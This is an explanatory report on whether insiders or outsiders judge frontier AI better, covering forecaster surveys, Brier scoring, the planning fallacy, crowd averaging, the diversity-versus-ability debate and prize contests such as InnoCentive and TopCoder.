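# When outsiders judge frontier technology better than insiders, and how to use their judgement in AI safety decisions

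## Who counts as an outsider and how judgements are scored

Organisations that build a technology usually know the most about it. Outsiders still sometimes solve problems that the staff could not, or predict more accurately how the technology will develop, and sometimes they do much worse. Whose judgement to trust is an open question for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A handful of companies build these systems, and much of the evidence about their capabilities stays inside those companies.

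A board deciding on a release, a regulator drafting a safety rule and a funder choosing research projects can each hear very different forecasts depending on whom they ask. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed its own staff and American adults, 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults said they expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a chance of 60% or more that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

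People outside the companies tend to name later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies, asked a panel when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) the median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, named 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. (A superforecaster is a generalist chosen for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, competitions in which people give probabilities for stated events and organisers score them on the outcomes.)

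Averaging these answers would make no sense because they concern three different events and the people who gave them differ in several ways.

### Four things "outsider" can mean

An outsider may have no job at the company, no training in AI, no access to unpublished results, or no stake in the outcome. People are often outsiders in some of these ways but not others. A former employee no longer has the job but remembers last year's unpublished results and may still own shares. A physicist the company hired last month has the job and the access but trained in another field. An engineer at a rival AI company doesn't have the job but has all the relevant training and a strong stake in the outcome.

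This report defines insiders and outsiders by employment and access, because these matter most for the problem a board or regulator faces. An insider works at the organisation building the technology and sees its unpublished results. An outsider does neither. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators to whom an AI company gives staff-like access, so they fall between the two.

Some outsiders are specialists from another field, such as economists who forecast AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on dozens of them recruited for the panel just mentioned, known as LEAP. Others are volunteers, like those in the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes thousands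 of online recruits, 57% with postgraduate training. Each year the project named its most accurate 2% superforecasters. They are the best-known generalist forecasters, and about 70% kept their place from one year to the next, more than luck alone would produce.

Independent AI researchers are the outsiders closest to the companies. One example is the AI Futures group, whose *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts when AI will take over coding at the leading company. Its model draws on time horizon measurements published by METR, an independent evaluation group. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

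| Kind of outsider | Training | Access to unpublished results | Stake in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist from another field (a LEAP economist) | Deep, but not in AI | Usually none | Standing in their own field |
| Volunteer (a Good Judgment Project recruit) | Anything | None | Very little |
| Generalist forecaster (a superforecaster) | Forecasting practice | None | A record of accuracy to protect |
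| Independent AI researcher (the AI Futures group) | AI | Little; mostly works from published measurements | Often a public position, sometimes funding that depends on it |

None of the four outsiders works at the company whose technology is in question. The last column is the least certain, because a volunteer can own AI shares and an independent researcher can have no stake in the answer.

### Why subject experts are not insiders

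Most studies relevant to the board's problem compare generalist forecasters with subject experts, meaning people with professional knowledge of the field. Most of these experts do not work at AI companies. LEAP began with 339 experts, and by the Forecasting Research Institute's own count 20 of them (6%) worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. In another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 66.3% of the 111 respondents were academics and 16.3% worked in industry.

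The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals with one another, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, not far above the 5% expected by chance. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at those five companies, so the group's median could easily hide a distinct view among them. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence that people at AI companies forecast much like everybody else.

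There is some reason to think that researchers inside frontier AI companies share a distinct view. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and four had left frontier companies and were counted as a separate group. All seven company researchers described regular discussions of self-improving AI at work. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth, and some had barely considered it. One former company researcher attributed the difference to insiders having seen how quickly earlier objections failed. Other interviewees pointed to self-selection, because believers leave academia for the companies, and to incentives, because investors reward companies for large promises while reviewers reward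 academics for criticism.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part, and the sample was not random. Although the interviews are good evidence of how the two groups differ, they are poor evidence of how much. Sacher and colleagues did survey insiders, but they compared them with the general public and left out the subject experts in between.

So evidence about subject experts applies only in part to insiders. If superforecasters match AI professors on some set of questions, that is evidence of how much knowledge of the field adds to general forecasting skill. Insiders have that knowledge and also see unpublished results, which should help their judgement, but they are self-selected and hold shares in their companies, which may not. We can't learn from a study of professors which of these matters more. The gap in access between insiders and outsiders may also widen. Of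 the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release.

### Solving, forecasting and assessing

"Judgement" covers three tasks, and a person can be good at one of them and hopeless at another.

Solving a problem means producing something that works, such as a method that detects when an AI system is deceiving its users. A test can often show whether it works. Only the best answer counts, so a thousand failed attempts do little harm if one succeeds.

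Forecasting an outcome means stating how likely an event is before anyone knows whether it will happen. One brilliant forecast among a thousand is of little use because nobody can pick it out in advance, so the average accuracy of a forecaster or group is what matters.

Assessing a claim means deciding whether somebody else's statement is true. Suppose a company states that its new model gives a novice no real help in making a pathogen. An assessor needs to see the company's experiments or have enough access to repeat them. Later events may never show whether the assessor was right. If no attack follows, the model may have been harmless, or nobody may have tried one.

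A superforecaster's record is weak evidence that she could find the flaw in a safety test, and winning a programming contest is no evidence that someone can estimate probabilities well.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast that anyone can score has three parts: an event, a date and a probability. Clark's has all three. Resolution is the settling of the question by a known outcome, and once a question resolves, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over N questions, with probabilities p and outcomes o, the score is the average:

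Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. (The Good Judgment Project used an older version that runs from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, halving its figures puts them on the scale used here.)

An invented example shows how confidence affects the score. Two forecasters answer the same four questions about an AI company, all with the same deadline. They lean the same way on every question, but the confident one gives probabilities of 95% or 5% and the cautious one gives 70% or 30%.

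| Event by the deadline | Happened? | Confident | Squared gap | Cautious | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company releases a new model | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| The model tops a named benchmark | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| A regulator fines the company | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 30% | 0.09 |
| The company reports a serious safety incident | Yes | 5% | 0.9025 | 30% | 0.49 |
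| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.2275** | | **0.19** |

(A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems.) Both forecasters favoured the correct outcome on three questions out of four, but the cautious one scored better overall. The confident forecaster lost more ground on the one miss than they gained on the three near-perfect answers. Had there been no incident, the confident forecaster would have looked far better, scoring 0.0025 against 0.09. With these particular probabilities, the confident approach gives a better score only for someone who favours the correct outcome more than 82.5% of the time, and four questions are far too few to tell whether a forecaster does.

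The score also has a property that makes it hard to game. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only if she states what she believes, so bluffing and hedging both worsen her expected score. The second term is her remaining uncertainty about the event, which she can reduce only by learning more. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules, and Murphy and colleagues tie their panellists' rewards to such rules for that reason.

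A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A calibrated forecaster who always says 80% scores 0.16, which Kokotajlo places near the middle of the field in the intelligence agency's tournament. One who knows enough to say 93%, and is right 93% of the time, scores about 0.07, close to the best superforecasters. Calibration alone is therefore a modest achievement. Someone who always gives the yearly average as the chance of rain tomorrow is also calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

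Crowd forecasts can generally match the rate at which events happen and still be systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes this pattern in an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. If a group's past errors lean in a known direction, an analyst can correct for them. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, does this in its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which adjusts its experts' probabilities for their earlier pessimism.

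### What a fair comparison requires

We can say that outsiders forecast better than insiders, or the reverse, only if both groups answered the same questions on the same date, their forecasts were pooled in the same way, and both accept how the questions were resolved.

Forecasters' scores are comparable only if their questions match, because some questions are harder than others. The tournament that the Good Judgment Project won used questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. Adding near-certain questions would improve everyone's Brier score. Wording matters too, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys give substantially different results when a question is framed differently. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI systems' forecasting that also scores people, handles this well by giving each of its 500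 members of the public and 39 superforecasters 20 questions drawn at random from the same 200.

The date of a forecast matters more in AI than in slower-moving subjects. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, roughly the point at which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2060. In a similar survey a year later, it was 2047. A 13-year gap between insiders' answers from 2023 and outsiders' answers from 2022 could therefore be due entirely to when they were asked. Even a few weeks can matter, and Bright Line Watch compares forecasts made between 16 June and 27 July, though it does report the dates.

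A pooled forecast combines many people's forecasts into one, often by taking the median, and is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it. Comparing one person with a pool therefore favours the pool. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* raised this objection to a comparison of single AI models with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The same objection applies to comparing Clark's 60% with a panel's median. The result can also depend on whose forecasts are pooled. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a pool of the ten best AI forecasting systems finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professional forecasters, a statistical tie, while a pool of all 274 systems finished 12.08 points behind.

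*ForecastBench* used the median for both of its human groups, but the superforecasters gave about eight answers per question, while the other group had 500 people answering 20 questions each, which works out to about 50 per question. Groups can also differ in effort. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first LEAP surveys and the median expert spent 44, so any lead the superforecasters had there might partly reflect the extra time.

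Public arguments about AI most often fail the condition that both sides agree on how a prediction will be resolved. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. He and a critic could look at the same system at the end of 2027 and both think they had been right. Murphy and colleagues note that when a question is ambiguous, people with opposite views can each claim to have been more accurate. They discarded one of their own questions, on AI use in school lessons, because so many respondents had misread it.

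Some events are hard to define precisely, so the LEAP researchers use later opinion to decide whether they have happened. Their question about AI that outperforms professionals resolves when more than half the panellists agree that such a system exists. The system must be commercially available, beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This rule eventually gives a clear answer, but the forecaster is now predicting what a panel will think, which is not quite the same as predicting what AI will do. The two are easy to confuse, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its launch report after critics found an error in its treatment of another question of this type, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

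Meeting these conditions takes time. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores superforecasters and subject experts in a single tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It scores their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025.

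## Sorting questions by what each side can know

A board should work out what kind of question it is asking before choosing whom to ask, because insiders know far more than outsiders about some kinds of question and hardly any more about others. It can do this much sooner than it could find out which group forecasts better. A board can't wait three years for that result, which would apply only to questions like the ones in that tournament.

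Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model with detailed knowledge of biology. "Is it safe to release?" sounds like one question, but it contains at least four, each from a different class:

- Does the model refuse every request on a fixed list of dangerous ones? Anyone with access to the model can check the answer at once.
- Will somebody publish a way round its safeguards in the next year? This resolves within a year or two.
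- Will the release make a deliberately caused epidemic more likely over the next 20 years? This will not resolve before the decision.
- If somebody does get round the safeguards, will the company withdraw the model? This concerns the insiders' own conduct.

| Class of question | What insiders could know better | What outsiders could know better |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can check the answer at once | How the system works and what the staff have already tried | Methods from other fields |
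| It resolves within a year or two | Unpublished results and release plans | How often similar forecasts came true |
| It will not resolve before the decision | How the technology could cause the outcome | How attackers, governments and markets behave |
| It concerns the insiders' own conduct | Their intentions, internal records and the pressures on them | How other companies behaved in the same position |

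For questions in the first class, the board needs a good test more than a good judge, and it can take answers from anybody. A board that meets next month won't learn the answers to questions in the second or third class in time, but these classes differ in whether anyone can build up a record. People who forecast events a year away soon have dozens of scores, which the board can look up, while nobody has a score for 20-year forecasts about epidemics.

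The fourth class overlaps the others, since a question about conduct may also resolve next month. When a question fits more than one class, the fourth should take priority, because executives can make their own forecast about withdrawing a model come true or false, and they benefit if a regulator believes they would withdraw it.

### What insiders know

Insiders have three main advantages. First, they see unpublished results, so a researcher may know the next model's benchmark scores while everybody else has to forecast them. Second, they have tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain by doing the work and can't easily write down. An engineer may sense that a training run is going wrong before she can point to a number that proves it. Third, they have some control over what happens next. Clark's forecast about an AI model training its successor depends partly on whether companies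 such as his let one try.

Insiders have less of an advantage on questions about the world outside their company. They don't see rivals' unpublished results, and they can't learn from a training log how quickly hospitals will buy AI or how a legislature will vote. Even for questions about the company's own models, a board should want evidence that private information improves forecasts, just as it would for secret information in intelligence work.

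### The inside view and the planning fallacy

Insiders also make errors that come from being close to the work. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributed overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which means predicting a project's outcome from its own plan and details. The outside view means starting from how similar projects turned out. Despite the names, insiders and outsiders can each take either view.

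Their best-known example is one of Kahneman's own projects. In 1976 he was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought their own team was slightly below average. The team carried on as before and finished about eight years later.

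The expert was on the team and already knew about the other teams when he wrote down his first estimate, but he didn't use that knowledge until somebody asked him a different question. A board can likewise ask a company's staff how long the last five safeguards took, instead of asking when a new one will be ready. One project proves little, though, and Kahneman admitted in a later account for McKinsey Quarterly that the expert's informal survey fell short of scientific standards.

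The planning fallacy is expecting your own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured it in five studies of university students. In the first, 37 students near the end of an honours thesis predicted when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished before the study closed had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than half of the students finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. The predictions were still informative, because students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77). Somebody who knew the usual delay could have added it to each prediction and forecast the finish dates quite well.

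The students were also overconfident. In the second study, they were on average 74% certain that they would finish their academic projects by the time they predicted, but they did so for only 37% of them. In a third study, students thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task, and only 7% were about past experience.

The fifth study comes closest to comparing insiders with outsiders. Forty-one students had predicted when they would finish a computer assignment. Another 123 students each predicted when one of the 41 would finish, knowing that person's deadline and own prediction. Some also saw the person's plans, some saw their past finishing times, and some saw both.

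| | People doing the task | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 5.5 days | 8.5 days |
| Average actual time | 6.8 days | 6.8 days |
| Average error, ignoring direction | 1.8 days | 2.7 days |
| Mentioned the person's past experience | 2.4% | 48.0% |

The observers paid much more attention to the past and avoided the optimism, but they were too pessimistic instead and no more accurate. Their average error was larger, though not by a statistically significant amount. The midpoint of the two groups' average predictions is 7.0 days, very close to the truth, so the observers may have been most useful because their error offset the other group's.

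Both groups were students and the task took about a week, which is very different from forecasting frontier AI. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, cites studies that found it across personal, academic and work tasks, so it should also affect a company's forecasts of its own deadlines. These findings are much weaker evidence about when AI will reach some capability, since that depends on what rivals do and how hard the problem turns out to be.

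*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reports that paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. An AI company racing its rivals is closer to the second case. Some bad forecasts are deliberately misleading. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) sets out both delusion and deception as explanations for the poor record of large projects on cost and performance. A board can help a deluded forecaster by asking about similar projects, but a forecaster who is deceiving the board can choose flattering comparisons.

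### The certainty trough

Insiders differ in how close they are to the evidence. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied this in the history of nuclear missile guidance, drawing on 140 interviews with guidance engineers, military officers and defence officials for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he argued that people's trust in a technology does not simply increase the closer they are to it.

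The certainty trough is a dip in a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology's production. People who produce the knowledge, for example by testing guidance systems, are fairly uncertain because they know which assumptions are weak. Committed users, who rely on the results without producing them, are the most certain. People further away who oppose the technology or favour a rival one are the most uncertain. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's post on MacKenzie's work, gives the example of Barry Goldwater, who made doubts about missile accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

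MacKenzie's graph is a sketch without measured values, and its pattern doesn't fit every field. Lahsen, who interviewed and observed climate modellers, found that producers and users were hard to separate, and that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their models' shortcomings. Extending the pattern to AI companies is therefore a guess, but acting on it takes little effort. The researcher who ran a safety test and the executive who quotes its result are both insiders, but a board that has heard only from the executive should also hear from the researcher.

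### Bias, spread and correlation

Forecasters can remove a bias without becoming more accurate. In another study, Buehler and colleagues had some students connect their past experience with the task before predicting when they would finish it. This removed the optimism but didn't reduce their average error, because they were now about as likely to predict too late as too early.

Bias is the average amount by which someone's forecasts miss in one direction. Spread is how widely the forecasts scatter around their own average, measured as a standard deviation. Together they give the average squared error:

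Mean squared error = bias² + spread²

Suppose several people forecast how many months a company will take to finish a new safeguard. One insider has a bias of 10 months and a spread of 5. Each outsider has a bias of only 2 months, but a spread of 15 because they know less about the project.

| Forecast | Bias² | Spread² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insider | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| One outsider | 4 | 225 | 229 |
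| Average of 25 independent outsiders | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Average of 25 outsiders whose errors correlate at 0.5 | 4 | 117 | 121 |

The insider easily beats a single outsider but is less accurate than the average of 25 independent outsiders. Some outsiders guess too early and others too late, and Grim, Singer and colleagues explain in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few* that random errors like these tend to cancel. Averaging therefore divides the outsiders' squared spread by 25. The typical error, measured as the square root of the mean squared error, is under 4 months for the crowd and about 11 months for the insider.

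Most of that gain vanishes if the outsiders make the same mistakes. They may have read the same article or relied on the same published measurements. If the errors of any two outsiders correlate at r, the squared spread of an average of n people is

spread² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as the crowd grows. With r at 0.5, an unlimited number of outsiders would have a mean squared error of 116.5, which two fully independent outsiders could match. At the same r, a board with 25 forecasts from people who all follow the same few researchers has the equivalent of fewer than two independent opinions.

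Averaging does not reduce a shared bias. The average of estimates from twenty-five insiders who share a bias of 10 but are otherwise independent would still have a mean squared error of 101. If the outsiders shared a bias of 11, their average would have an error of 130, slightly worse than the single insider's. The crowd has a lower error in the table only because the example gives it a small bias. Real outsiders may not have a small bias, and Buehler and colleagues' observers had a larger average bias than the people they were judging.

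Subtracting a known bias would cut the insider's mean squared error from 125 to 25, far below the correlated crowd's. But estimating a bias requires resolved questions. A board can get these for one-year forecasts. For 20-year forecasts it can't, so it has no way to tell an accurate insider from a biased one. Mixing the groups is a reasonable fallback. A simple average of the uncorrected insider's forecast and the correlated crowd's has a mean squared error of 71.5, better than either alone, if the insider's errors are unrelated to the crowd's.

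### When one good answer is enough

When anyone can check a solution, a large group of outsiders can be more likely to solve a problem than a stronger in-house team. Suppose the team has a 20% chance of solving it and each of 100 independent outsiders has a 1% chance. The chance that every outsider fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, roughly three times the team's chance. This is the reasoning behind broadcast search, which means publishing a problem to a wide, self-selecting crowd and paying for the best solution.

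If all 100 people use the same method and succeed or fail together, their combined chance of success is still 1%, so a problem setter gains more from a second method than from another hundred people using the first.

The crowd's 63% is also only the chance that someone submits a working solution, which the problem setter still has to find. Suppose a test passes every solution that works and 5% of those that don't. An in-house solution that passes has an 83% chance of working, because it had a fairly good chance to begin with. An outsider's solution that passes has only a 17% chance, because about five useless entries pass for each good one. A test that is good enough for the company's own work may therefore be far too weak for a crowd's, and a better test may cost more than the search.

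Groups can do badly when nobody can easily show that an answer is right. *The more the merrier?*, a study of group decisions, concludes that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems of this kind.

No one can test a forecast this way before the event, and waiting for a few results doesn't help much. If 100 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about three will get all five right, and their sixth answer will still be no better than chance. A board with 100 forecasts should pool them or give more weight to people with long records.

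### Do diverse groups beat the best people?

The 63% calculation assumes that people work alone, but they can also build on one another's attempts. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that when people do this, a randomly chosen group can beat a group made up of the best individuals.

They tested this in a simulation with 2,000 possible solutions arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a program with three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It moved forward by one of its steps whenever that led to a higher value and stopped when none did. The next solver then started from that point. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56, and groups of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.53. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so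 they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that, for some group sizes, a random group of solvers outperforms an equally large group of the best solvers from a bigger random pool. The theorem assumes that there is a single best solver, that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that none always finds the best solution, and that at least one solver can find an improvement whenever the current solution is not the best. In the proof, a large enough random group contains every type of solver, so it never gets stuck short of the best solution. If the pool is big enough, the "best" group consists entirely of copies of the single best solver, which sometimes gets stuck.

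Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, criticised both the theorem and the simulation. She showed that the theorem is false as stated, because it also needs every solution to have a different value, and argued that the corrected version is trivial. In her example, each face of a die represents one of six solvers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick all six, while the best fifty from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be copies of the same solver. All six together unsurprisingly do better than one solver copied fifty times, and an employer can't hire fifty copies of an applicant. Thompson reproduced the simulation's result, but when she picked groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the typical random group. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness.

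Grim and colleagues found the simulation result robust under its own assumptions, with random groups winning 97.6% of 1,000 runs, but they disputed what "best" meant. The values around the circle were random, so a solver that did well on one circle had little advantage on the next, and the top performers owed more to luck than to ability. When they made neighbouring solutions similar in value, skill carried over between problems and groups of the best solvers won. When they also gave the solvers a wider range of possible step sizes, random groups won again.

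Romaniega (2023) proved in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that ability beats diversity under assumptions he considered more realistic. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability but finds that these models can't reliably show when.

The theorem is therefore poor support for preferring outsiders to experts. It certainly doesn't support preferring their forecasts, because every solver in the model can immediately and effortlessly see whether a new solution is better than the old one, and forecasters can't. Despite the criticism, a team stuck on a checkable problem will probably gain more from someone with a different method than from another person trained like the rest.

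### Signs of a question in the wrong class

A question has no immediately checkable answer if two competent reviewers disagree about whether a solution works, or if checking a solution takes longer than producing it. For example, a prize for the best plan to control a highly capable AI system might attract a hundred plans that the judges have no way to choose between.

Sometimes a quick test exists but only the company can run it. Insiders can then check the answer at once, while everyone else relies on the company to run the test properly and report the result. A regulator therefore has to judge the company's conduct.

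A near-term forecast may also be about conduct. To check, the board can ask an insider what would make the forecast wrong. If the answer is that an experiment might fail, the board can treat it as an ordinary forecast and look at people's track records. If the answer is that the chief executive might change her mind, the board should ask what commitments she has made and what she would lose by breaking them.

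The answer to a question about the distant future may depend on something that can be learned soon. A forecaster who worries about AI-assisted epidemics over the next 20 years may say that the result of one trial would change her mind. The trial might measure uplift, the improvement in a person's performance at a task when they have access to an AI system. The board can then ask people to forecast the trial's result, or pay for the trial. If she can't name any result in the next year or two that would change her estimate, the question probably belongs in the third class, and a good record on short-term questions is a weak reason to trust her answer.

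## Problems with checkable answers: contests and citizen science

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the scientific adviser to the board judging the entries, insisted that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, eventually solved the problem with an accurate clock.

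In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) retell this story as an early case of broadcast search. They studied 166 modern cases because one famous success can't show how often the method works or who tends to win.

### How a broadcast search works

The cases came from InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly in 2001 and publishes other firms' research problems. Each search had four steps:

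1. The firm's scientists and InnoCentive's staff wrote a two- or three-page statement of the problem, with a deadline, a prize and the criteria that a solution had to meet. InnoCentive sent news of it to everyone on its list.
2. Anyone interested accepted terms on confidentiality and ownership, then downloaded the full statement.
3. Some of these people worked on the problem and submitted a solution. They didn't know who else was trying.
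4. InnoCentive screened the submissions, and the firm's scientists judged the rest without knowing who had sent them. If a solution met the criteria, the firm paid the prize and took over the rights. Otherwise it paid nothing and couldn't use what it had read.

The problems came from 26 firms in ten countries, and the average prize was about $30,000. Most of the firms had tried to solve the problems in their own laboratories, some for years.

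| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| On InnoCentive's list | Up to 80,000 |
| Downloaded at least one full problem | 14,659 |
| Submitted at least one solution | 993 |
| Won at least one prize | 59 |

The firms accepted solutions to 49 of the 166 problems, or 29.5%. A typical problem had about 240 readers and 10 submissions. Solved problems attracted 17 submissions on average and unsolved ones 7. But in an earlier working paper on the same problems, *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving*, Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007) found that the number of submissions no longer predicted success once they accounted for how varied the submitters' scientific interests were. An increase of one standard deviation in that variety raised the chance of a solution by 39%.

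### Who won

Jeppesen and Lakhani wanted to know whether winners came from the centre of a problem's field or from its edges. To measure technical distance, they asked people who had submitted solutions to place the problem on a scale from 1 (inside their field of expertise) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). They used gender as a proxy for social marginality (exclusion from a profession's inner circle), because earlier research had found that women in science were often shut out of central positions.

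There were 320 complete answers, 39 of them from winners. Each step away from a person's own field predicted a 3.3-percentage-point higher chance of winning, and being a woman predicted a 23.4-point higher chance. Both figures are statistically corrected for the fact that people chose whether to submit.

One of the problems shows how distance might help. A firm found an abnormality in a drug study, and toxicologists inside and outside the company couldn't tell what it meant. After the firm broadcast the problem, a scientist with a PhD in protein crystallography solved it within weeks, using methods common in her field.

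Like her, most of the outsiders in this study were specialists. About 65% of the respondents had a PhD. Their average answer on the distance scale was 2.9, so the typical submitter thought the problem was within their field, though not at its centre. Nearly three-quarters of the winners had built on a solution that they or someone else had already developed. InnoCentive seems mostly to have found trained people who recognised that a method they knew would work on a related problem.

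The effect sizes are much less certain than the finding that such people exist. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out the 36 respondents who had worked in teams, the distance effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11). The gender effect is based on seven winning women in the survey. The paper's counts for all 993 submitters show a far smaller gap, which could easily be due to chance: 9 of the 113 women won (8.0%), as did 50 of the 880 men (5.7%).

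The estimated effect of distance also depends on the correction for who submits. With average values, the published model gives a person a 58% chance of winning, because it estimates what would happen if people submitted regardless of inclination. Only 12% of the respondents actually won. Starting from 12%, the same coefficient implies that each step of distance raises the chance of winning by roughly 1.7 percentage points, about half the published figure.

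### Did the outsiders beat the insiders?

The InnoCentive study can't show that outsiders solve problems better than a firm's own scientists, because of how problems and people entered it.

The firms had mostly failed to solve these problems first. Suppose a firm's chemists can solve every problem that needs only standard chemistry. The problems left over need other methods, so the winners will tend to come from other fields, even if chemists are much better at chemistry problems in general. A fair test would also broadcast the problems that the chemists had solved. Lakhani and colleagues acknowledged in the working paper that they had no comparable success rate for in-house laboratories. The firms also chose which problems to publish, and may have withheld the most commercially sensitive ones.

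The solvers also chose which problems to attempt. A biologist who opens a chemistry problem and has no idea how to solve it will close it, and only about 7% of the people who downloaded a problem submitted anything. The distant scientists in the survey are therefore the few who thought they had a relevant idea. A firm that assigned its problem to randomly chosen biologists would lose this advantage. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that success falls again at greater distances, where people rarely submit and the survey has little data.

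The survey also asked about distance only after the contests had ended, so a winner might well remember the problem as further from her field than it seemed at the time. The researchers also had ties to InnoCentive. Two of Lakhani's co-authors on the working paper worked there, and he joined its scientific advisory board after collecting the data.

Broadcast search is still a reasonable choice for an organisation whose staff are stuck. Outsiders solved three in ten of the problems that large research laboratories had failed to solve, which is impressive, and a firm that received no acceptable solution paid no prize. But the figure covers only problems that staff had already tried, so it isn't evidence for or against consulting outsiders first.

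### A contest with an in-house program to beat

A direct comparison of outsiders and insiders requires a problem that insiders have already solved to a known standard. *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues, 2013) used such a problem. Immune cells build their antibody genes by joining short gene segments, often adding, losing or changing some letters of DNA in the process. Immunologists want to work out from the finished gene which segments went into it. A co-author had written a program for this, called idAb. Researchers could also use MegaBLAST, a general tool from the US National Institutes of Health.

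The team rewrote the problem without any biology. Contestants saw strings of letters, each made by joining three pieces from three known lists, and had to write a program that identified the pieces quickly and accurately. The contest ran for two weeks on TopCoder, a website for programming competitions, with $6,000 in prizes. Of the 733 people who took part, 122 submitted code. None was a computational biologist, and only five had any background in the life sciences or in research and development.

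| Program | Accuracy | Time for a million sequences |
|---|---|---|
| MegaBLAST | 72% | 15,623 seconds |
| idAb (in-house) | 77% | 2,845 seconds |
| Contest entries, best on each measure | 80% | 16 seconds |

An accuracy of 80% was close to the highest possible, because some of the sequences had lost the information needed to identify their pieces. Thirty contestants were more accurate than MegaBLAST, and 16 were more accurate than idAb.

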